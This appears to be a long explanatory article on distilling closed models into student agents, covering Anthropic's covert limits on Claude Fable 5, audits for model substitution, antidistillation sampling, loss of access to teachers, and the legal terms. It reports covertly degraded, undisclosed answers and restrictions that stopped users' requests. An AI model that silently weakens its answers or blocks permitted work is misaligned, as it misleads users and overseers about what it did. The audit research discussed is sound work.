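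After the protests began, Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. It could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

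The critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their statements. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

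Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the strongest argument in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had every right to restrict its product, and called the visible filters for hacking and biology intellectually consistent. But he considered a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notice to the user, and said he could no longer trust it for his own work. The harm therefore extends well beyond 0.03% of requests, because a user in this field who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or Anthropic weakened it. An academic who measures the model's skill at AI research may also publish a figure that is too low.

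On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, on the developer service, return a reason for the refusal. It revised the system card on 11 June but kept the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the restriction as legitimate but calls the initial approach a serious mistake. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

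Visibility also has a drawback for users. Anthropic warned that they might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. The filters that were visible from the start were already very broad. An Understanding AI reporter set one off by asking "What is protein?", though the question soon worked normally (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). So Anthropic's technical explanation is plausible, but developers can work around a false alarm they see, unlike a weakened answer they don't know about.

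Version pinning would not have helped. Anthropic applied the limits while the model was running, so the weights could stay the same, and it replaced the limits within days without renaming the model.

### How many runs a hidden limit reaches

Suppose a developer had used Fable 5 under the original policy to record the 2,000 runs of 30 requests from the earlier example. If each request had a 0.03% chance of an altered answer, independently of the others, the chance that a run contained at least one would be

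1 − (1 − 0.0003)³⁰ ≈ 0.9%

That is about 18 of the 2,000 runs, which probably wouldn't harm the student. Slinko and colleagues' student performed only slightly worse even when half of its training runs were failures.

But 0.03% is an average over all of Anthropic's traffic, most of which is unrelated to building AI models. If the affected organisations were 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would have altered 0.03/0.1, or 30%, of their requests. The share would be smaller if these organisations sent more traffic than the average customer, as they may well do. The table shows how quickly the damage grows as the share of altered requests rises.

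| Share of requests altered | Runs with an altered answer, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 18 |
| 0.3% | 172 |
| 2% | 909 |
| 30% | All, or all but one |

A developer training an agent to speed up model training would be in the lower half of this table. The alterations are also hard to filter out in this kind of work. A test can reject code that crashes, but it would pass code that runs correctly at half the possible speed, and the student would learn to write slow code.

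It is also unrealistic to assume that answers are altered independently. Because the harness resends the history with each request, one page about distributed training may trigger the safeguard again in every later request. At the average rate, the developer should expect 18 altered answers among 60,000 requests. These could all fall in a single run, which would ruin that run but leave the others unaffected. In a job about the flagged subject, clustering would protect few runs because most would contain such a page.

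### Checking which model answered

The most sensitive audits need information that closed providers withhold. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies look for a host that answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores each answer by how surprising that model finds it:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the log of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor chooses the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, that centers the scores as close to zero as possible. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

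With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 test settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected substitution of a tenth of the answers. An audit costs under $0.16 in fees, but it requires the model's weights, so only the provider can run one on a closed teacher.

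Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect model changes from the returned text alone. They look for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely. At temperature zero a model should always return the likelier word, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences make the answer vary. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which one word appears every time. On altered versions of nine open-weight models, checking five such prompts three times each scored 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival method that used only text scored 0.61 at the same cost.

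A 23-day audit of 53 commercial services found lasting changes in eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The audit method has trouble with teachers that hide their reasoning, because the first word they write may never reach the auditor.

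In the longest monitoring study, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months, and used token probabilities to look for changes. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a developer who records a teacher's outputs for a month has about a 7% chance of the model changing during that time. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, and the 19 OpenAI services showed none. This is somewhat reassuring about closed teachers, but the study covered only models that return probabilities, and a one-letter prompt can't reveal a safeguard aimed at a particular subject. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

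Unofficial resellers are a much greater risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 that had been used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers, using questions designed to tell models apart. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Failing such a test doesn't prove substitution, and the three resellers may not represent the other 14. Still, readers of a paper that relied on such a service can't be confident which model it used. If Moonshot used Claude to answer Kimi users, as alleged, the hidden model in that case was the stronger one.

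A provider that wants to prove which model it serves could let an auditor mark the output. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each model a secret list of words to favour in the reasoning summaries that customers see. An auditor with the key to this list can then test whether a summary came from the advertised model. The test does not cover the answer itself, which a different model could have written, and it works only if the provider takes part.

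None of these methods would probably have exposed Fable 5's hidden limits. If 0.03% of answers are altered, 200 ordinary requests have about a 6% chance of producing at least one altered answer. An auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the answer as altered.

As simple precautions, developers can save the model ID, the date and any fallback notice with every response, and repeat a fixed set of tasks at the beginning, middle and end of the recording. If they also run the tasks in random order, a change in the teacher won't coincide with a change of subject. For a published study, releasing the trajectories (where privacy and the provider's terms allow it) lets others retrain the student even after the teacher has changed.

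### Answers altered to spoil training

Researchers have also designed ways to make a teacher's text useless for training while keeping it useful to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. Normally the choice depends on the token's probability p and the temperature τ. The method adds a second term:

new probability ∝ exp(log p / τ + λ · Δ)

Δ estimates how much worse a student would become at some task if it trained on that token. To calculate it, the provider must run a small stand-in student twice for every token. At λ = 0 the teacher samples normally, and a larger λ does more damage to students.

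This protection also gives honest customers worse answers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the teacher's answers get worse as λ rises, though students' results fall faster, and the altered text often contains recurring noise. The loss could be serious for agents because errors accumulate. If a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes 86% of 30-step tasks without a mistake. At 99% per step, it completes only 74%. A provider could limit the harm by altering answers only for suspicious accounts, but a false alarm would then give an honest customer poor answers with no explanation, as with Fable 5's hidden limits.

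Later methods try to improve this trade-off. One retrains only the teacher's last layer, so that the teacher still solves its tasks but its token probabilities differ as much as possible from a student's. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares that method with its own, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looks for alterations that are hard to notice, which would suit a provider but leave a developer with less evidence that anything was altered.

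These are research proposals, and Fable 5's distillation safeguard works openly. If a provider adopted one, keeping only the solved runs would not protect the developer, because the method aims to preserve correct answers. The developer would probably first notice that the student learned less than expected, and might blame the training recipe.

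## Losing access to the teacher

If a provider withdraws a teacher or closes a developer's account, the developer keeps only what they have stored themselves, usually the student's weights, the recorded trajectories and the training code. They can still run the student, retrain it, or train a different student on the same trajectories.

Teams that lose access to a teacher can't record it on new tasks or use it to grade runs or correct the student's mistakes. Losing corrections rules out methods such as WebKD, where the teacher rewrites the student's failed runs. Losing grading affects work such as that of Slinko and colleagues, who used Claude 4 Sonnet to find the harmful steps in 5,000 coding runs. Anthropic retired that model on 15 June 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, so a team repeating the work today needs another judge.

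Developers keep a student model only if they hold its weights. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned on its servers. It is also closing its fine-tuning service, which stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to show that a student can acquire a malicious teacher's traits from numbers, so outsiders will probably be unable to repeat that experiment on the original model.

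### The June 2026 suspension

Customers lost Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

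Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a Canadian programmer might send a request from an office in Chicago. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

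In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned clients that compliance could extend to any internal tool or agent that sends requests to a controlled model. Such tools include harnesses that record trajectories.

The directive did not explain the security concern. Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no technical case to compare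 with these tests.

Opinions on the government's motive differed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The motive hardly matters to customers, because they could not have predicted the order from their own conduct or prevented it by acting differently.

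On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and to the large cloud services later. The outage lasted a little over two and a half weeks. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

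Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. A developer who recorded coding runs in both June and July would therefore have slightly different teachers for the two halves of the dataset.

Suppose a developer had started on release day and planned to record 2,000 runs at an even pace over two weeks. They would have had about 500 when the model became unavailable. Those runs would still have been good for training, but the developer would have had to choose between switching teachers and waiting. Finishing with Opus 4.8 would have mixed runs from two teachers. Waiting could have taken indefinitely long, because on 12 June nobody outside the government could say whether the outage would last days or years.

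### Retirement dates

Providers also retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. They announce retirement dates in advance, so a developer can at least finish recording first. The table shows how much notice Anthropic and OpenAI currently promise.

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public release | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
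| OpenAI, general release | 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised version | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: announced 1 October 2026, ends 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview | Sometimes only 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: announced 5 November 2026, ends 1 February 2027 |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shut down on 14 January 2027. In a thread title on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". The complaint looks justified under the current policy, because both models were general releases.

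Sixty days is enough time to finish a recording job, but not to repeat a study that someone else publishes the following year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release. Anthropic lists the loss to comparative research among the drawbacks of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but researchers with deadlines cannot rely on that.

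Providers sometimes remove a setting but keep the model available. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's service rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards already rejected unusual values. A recipe that raises the temperature to get varied attempts at the same task won't run on those models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' check for unannounced model changes won't run either, because it needs a temperature of zero.

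### Ownership, bans and identity checks

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from those countries (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argues that such firms can be forced to share data with their governments and could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation. A software company in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese firm bought 51% of it, even if its staff and work stayed the same.

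A provider can also suspend accounts by mistake. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records that in April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and staff lost access to workflows and data. Belo complained publicly that it could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

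Belo was not distilling, as far as the reports show. A developer who sends tens of thousands of similar automated requests looks much more like the distillation campaigns that providers try to detect, and so is probably more likely to be flagged by mistake. A developer who loses the account would also lose access to any trajectories that exist only as uploaded files or hosted transcripts. Copying each run to local storage as it finishes is a simple precaution.

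Providers increasingly ask customers to verify their identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration number. OpenAI may ask for business documents and can decline an application. It lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which could be awkward for a freelancer who has already verified for a client.

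Such checks could change how the next export order works. If Anthropic had held every user's passport details in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans and cut off only foreigners. That would have spared many customers, but foreign developers would still have lost access, and fewer American companies would have had a reason to press for the model's return.

### When the price changes

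Usage limits and extra charges may keep a developer from using a model that is still available. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and would then have to buy usage credits. Users objected, and Anthropic extended the subscription access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

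For someone recording trajectories through a subscription, the cost per run would have jumped within two weeks. Developers on the commercial service already paid by the token, so this change did not affect them, although a provider can raise those prices too. Price rises especially affect long agent runs, because the harness resends the history at every step and the developer pays for it each time.

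### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A customer can also lose a teacher because of a dispute between the provider and a government. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported.

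The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March, a label the government had never applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

In August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

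On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

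Anthropic petitioned for further review on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems and stops contractors from installing it there.

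A contractor that used Claude only as a teacher is in an uncertain position. If the student runs on the contractor's own machines and never contacts Anthropic, Anthropic can't shut it down. But the student may have learned some of Claude's refusals, which were part of the Pentagon's complaint. The court was dealing with Claude itself, so a cautious contractor would ask before delivering such an agent.

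### Why a student may need a better teacher

A developer can lose a teacher and keep a perfectly good student. Whether that student can go on improving depends on how the developer trains it. Under plain imitation, the average loss at each step is

H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term measures how variable the teacher's actions are, and the student can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reaches zero when the student acts exactly as the teacher does, mistakes included, which leaves no difference for training to correct.

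Training only on the teacher's successful runs somewhat raises the limit that the teacher's ability sets on the student. If the teacher solves a task in three attempts out of ten, a student trained on those three may become more reliable than the teacher. But the student has no successful runs to learn from on tasks the teacher never solves.

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues made the best-known case against imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, except on tasks well covered by the imitation data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style, which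 impressed the raters. Adding imitation data helped little, while starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

The paper also found that imitating one narrow skill worked much better than copying ChatGPT in general. Later work on agents fits this finding. Slinko and colleagues' student model more than quadrupled its score on real software faults by imitating runs that solved the task, and style can raise a human rater's score much more easily than it can make software tests pass. So the 2023 result is still a good reason to be wary of broad imitation and subjective ratings, but not of training an agent for a particular job.

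Reinforcement learning made the larger difference, because it rewards the student for succeeding, not for resembling the teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model, R1-Zero, to reason by rewarding correct answers, with no worked solutions to imitate first. Its score on a hard mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But when DeepSeek tried both methods on a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the model gained more from imitating a strong teacher than from practice. It scored 47.0% on the same competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after imitating DeepSeek's finished R1 model.

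One reason is that a student can't learn from rewards it never earns. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ishmam and Marino's web agent completed 1.0% of its tasks before training and 29.8% after plain imitation of its teacher. If all tasks were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a task would rise from about 8% to about 94%. Losing the teacher after the first round of training therefore does less harm than losing it before.

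Researchers disagree about how much a student model can then improve through reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that it mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve if given enough attempts, whereas distillation could add new ways of reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year with a much longer training run. They started with a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and after training it solved some problems that it had previously failed on every attempt.

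Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell success from failure. A program can run tests on a coding agent's work or check whether a shopping agent chose the right product, but no simple program can decide whether a legal memo is sound. Developers often ask a strong model to grade such work, and if that model is the closed teacher, they still depend on it.

### Open models can disappear too

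Open-weight models are not permanent either. Their makers can stop releasing new versions or publish the next one under a stricter licence. Most developers also use large open models through a hosting company, which may drop them at short notice. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model from its hosted service, though it may adjust this for commercial models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic promises 60 days for Claude. A host can also serve a different model under the same name, as Together AI did.

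A provider can withdraw or alter a model it hosts, but not a copy of the weights that the developer has downloaded. A model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. The developer can publish the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, so that another team can confirm years later that it has the same teacher. If a host retires the model, the developer can move the file to another machine or host.

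Running a downloaded model is harder than storing it. The largest open models need a server with several expensive graphics processors, and a developer who can't afford to buy one will still have to rent. The downloaded copy also won't contain information about later software releases unless someone trains it further.

Having a copy of an open model's weights does not guarantee the legal right to use or share them. The Pentagon could bar its contractors from using a particular open model, even if they already had the weights on their own disks. Export rules could also restrict who else may receive the weights. But a government would have to enforce such restrictions against each holder of a copy, whereas the June directive required only a letter to one company.

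## What the terms of service forbid and whether they bind

Providers usually let the customer own the teacher's answers but restrict which models the customer may train with them. A developer can therefore have every trajectory saved on their own disk and still have agreed not to train on it.

### Ownership with a restriction attached

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer whatever rights Anthropic has in Claude's outputs, as long as the customer complies with the terms. They forbid the customer to access Claude to build a competing product, which includes training competing models, or to help anyone else try. The same ban applies to customers who buy Claude through Amazon, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats it.

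OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 contains a similar ban with two exceptions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of contract wording, shows the same ownership clause still in place in August 2026. Google says it won't claim ownership of what Gemini generates. The strictest rule is in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October. SpaceXSI is the SpaceX company that now sells xAI's Grok models.

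| Provider | Owner of the output | What the customer may not train | What the terms expressly allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer, if it complies with the terms | Competing AI models | Exceptions that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI | The customer | Models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Models that mainly sort or classify data, if the customer keeps them in-house; models on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service |
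| Google | Google claims no ownership | Models that compete with its services | No specific kind of model |
| SpaceXSI | The customer | Any AI system | Whatever the customer's order form permits |

SpaceXSI's rule applies whether or not the student competes with Grok, so a company that trained a spam filter on Grok's labels would break it. An earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service*, banned products "similar to or competitive with" its services and separately banned distilling the model's behaviour.

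Google also forbids customers from training on answers that Gemini produces with its built-in Google Search feature, or on any Google Maps data. A developer recording a research agent for training data would have to give the agent a different search tool or leave out the trajectories that use Google's.

### What counts as competing

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines competition in its contract. Anthropic tries to explain it in a help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, which allows tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarisation, information extraction and anomaly detection, but forbids general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation.

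The page is hard to apply because it contradicts itself. Near the top, Anthropic prohibits training any AI model without its written permission, but further down it permits training models that don't compete. The list of forbidden uses then includes "using Outputs as training targets", which is what supervised fine-tuning does. A developer who trains a sentiment classifier on 5,000 customer reviews labeled by Claude is building a tool on the permitted list, but is also using outputs as training targets. The sensible reading is that Anthropic objects only to competing students, but a cautious lawyer would want written confirmation.

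OpenAI's clause is also broad because it forbids the student from competing with OpenAI's products and services, which include coding agents and business software as well as models. OpenAI keeps adding products, so a student that competed with none of them when the developer planned it may compete with one by the time it is finished.

The two clauses also differ on timing. OpenAI restricts what the customer does with the output, whenever that happens, while Anthropic restricts accessing the service for a forbidden purpose. Suppose a company uses Claude to answer customers' emails, keeps the answers, and later decides to train a competing model on them. That would be a breach under wording like OpenAI's, but under Anthropic's the company could argue that it never accessed Claude in order to compete.

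### Official distillation services

Providers also sell distillation themselves. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced a service that stored a large model's answers and used them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model. That December Amazon announced a similar feature for Bedrock, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be the teacher and Claude 3 Haiku its student.

This is legally the safest kind of distillation, but the least useful to someone who wants independence. The customer gets a cheaper model for a particular job, but the provider keeps the weights. OpenAI's exception for its own fine-tuning service will also be of little use once that service stops accepting new jobs in January.

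### Licences for open-weight models

Open-weight licences range from almost no conditions to a complete ban on training on outputs. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and explicitly allowed distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, both from 2025, use the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict training on outputs.

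Meta banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. It dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but anyone who distributes a student trained on that model's outputs must start the student's name with "Llama". Under Google's Gemma 3 licence, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, so Google's list of prohibited uses applies to the student too. Under Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence, very large commercial products must display the model's name.

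xAI went furthest. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, prohibits using the model's outputs to train any foundational or general-purpose model, apart from permitted modifications of xAI's own. A developer can download those weights and still not have permission to use them as a teacher for an unrelated general model. The licence is therefore something to check for each release, since the same company may change its terms from one to the next.

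### Four builders

A hospital might want an agent to read referral letters and book appointments, for its own staff only. The hospital sells nothing, so it is hard to call it a competitor of Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's in-house exception covers models that mainly sort or classify, so it wouldn't cover an agent that also acts and writes. The hospital would have to rely on the general argument that an unsold agent doesn't compete. Google's Gemini API terms forbid use in clinical practice, which probably rules out deciding which patient is urgent but not booking appointments. SpaceXSI would have to allow the training in an order form and sign a further agreement before it received health records.

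A university that records and publishes 10,000 trajectories isn't training a competing model itself, but somebody else might use them to train one. Anthropic forbids customers to support a third party in doing so. Publishing a dataset for research, with no particular company in mind, is a weak kind of support, so the university would have a good defence. The defence would be weaker if it advertised the dataset as a way to copy Claude. SpaceXSI's customers must not permit any third party to train on the output, and it is difficult to see how an open download could comply.

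Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose a preview model's output to third parties, which would rule out publishing it. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its main enterprise platform. The university would need to check the list before it starts recording.

The start-up selling a customer-support agent is the hardest of the four to advise. It can call Claude or GPT inside its product, which is what the services are for. Training a student model to replace them is riskier because, although a support agent for one airline is much narrower than a general chatbot, it still writes free text, and OpenAI sells to the same businesses. OpenAI's in-house exception doesn't help, because the start-up sells the model. Even if no provider sues, a buyer or investor will probably ask which teacher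 the start-up used, and an uncertain answer could lower the price. Written permission or an open-weight teacher would avoid that uncertainty.

The terms are clearest for a laboratory training a general model. All four providers forbid it from training on their models' outputs without special permission. It can instead use DeepSeek R1 or another teacher with a permissive licence.

### The person who downloads the dataset

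Suppose a company downloads the university's 10,000 trajectories from a public website, without signing anything, and trains a general assistant on them. It has made no promise to the provider. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can bind at most the people who deal with the provider, so they don't bind someone who only gets the output from someone else.

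The result may be the same even if the company has its own OpenAI account. The OpenAI agreement defines "Output" as what the service returns to the customer's own input, and separately excludes answers to other users. Read literally, the ban on competing models doesn't cover answers that the university obtained. Anthropic's clause applies to accessing Claude for a forbidden purpose, and the company obtained the trajectories without accessing Claude. The company would need to avoid using its own account elsewhere in the project, for example to grade the student model's work.

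The company loses some of this protection if it paid the university to record the trajectories, because the provider could then accuse it of inducing a breach of contract. It also loses some if it had to accept a research-only licence before downloading them, because it has then promised the university to use them only for research. A provider can also close the company's account without winning any legal argument. Anthropic's terms, for example, let it end the contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

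This is a large gap in the providers' protection. A customer who publishes the data in breach of the terms may be liable, but contract law doesn't stop people who later obtain the data from copying it. Privacy law still applies to the personal data in the trajectories, whoever holds it.

### Copyright in the answers

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that a provider probably doesn't own its model's outputs and may not own the weights either. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose only listed creator was an AI system. The weights may be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect a procedure for calculating something.

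The providers' contracts make a copyright claim even harder. OpenAI and SpaceXSI assign any rights they have in the output to the customer, so they would be suing over rights they no longer hold. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, which might let it argue that a customer in breach never received them. But if the output was never protected by copyright, Anthropic would still have no copyright to enforce.

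The same reasoning weakens open-weight licences. A licence permits something the owner could otherwise prevent. If nobody owns the weights, xAI's ban on training would have to work as an ordinary contract with each person who downloads them, and so would a responsible-use clause that most people want enforced.

### Contract without copyright

A provider's most obvious claim is breach of contract. If a developer opened an account in their own name and clicked to accept the terms, an American court will normally find that a contract exists. It is less clear whether copyright law overrides that contract.

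Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law displaces state claims that amount to copyright under another name. Henderson and Lemley argue that if Congress left a kind of text free for anyone to copy, a company may be unable to take it back with a web page of terms. The courts disagree on how far this goes:

| Case | What the defendant copied | Result |
|---|---|---|
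| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, Chicago, 1996 | A telephone directory with no copyright protection | The court enforced the licence |
| *ML Genius v. Google*, New York, 2022 | Song lyrics transcribed by a website that didn't own them | Copyright law overrode the contract claim |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, San Francisco, 2024 | Public posts on X | The court dismissed the claims over copying |

A provider can reasonably reply that its situation differs from X's. Bright Data had copied posts that X's users wrote and that anyone could read. A developer who uses a closed teacher buys a service, has the provider's machines produce new text, and promises in return not to use the service against the provider. The judges in *ProCD* reasoned similarly that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. I expect at least some courts to accept this argument against a direct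 customer, but it doesn't help the provider against the company that downloaded the university's dataset.

The mirage argument is weaker in Europe. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database with no copyright or database protection could still restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. Irish law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The terms may therefore be easier to enforce against a hospital in Lyon than against a start-up in San Francisco.

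A provider that wins its case might not recover much money. Anthropic's contract excludes lost profits and limits damages to the fees of the previous 12 months, so a developer who spent $20,000 on trajectories would owe at most $20,000 for the breach itself. OpenAI could recover more, because a customer who breaks its restrictions can owe lost profits, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. Both companies can also ask a court to order the developer to stop. Neither contract gives the provider ownership of the student model or expressly requires the developer to delete it.

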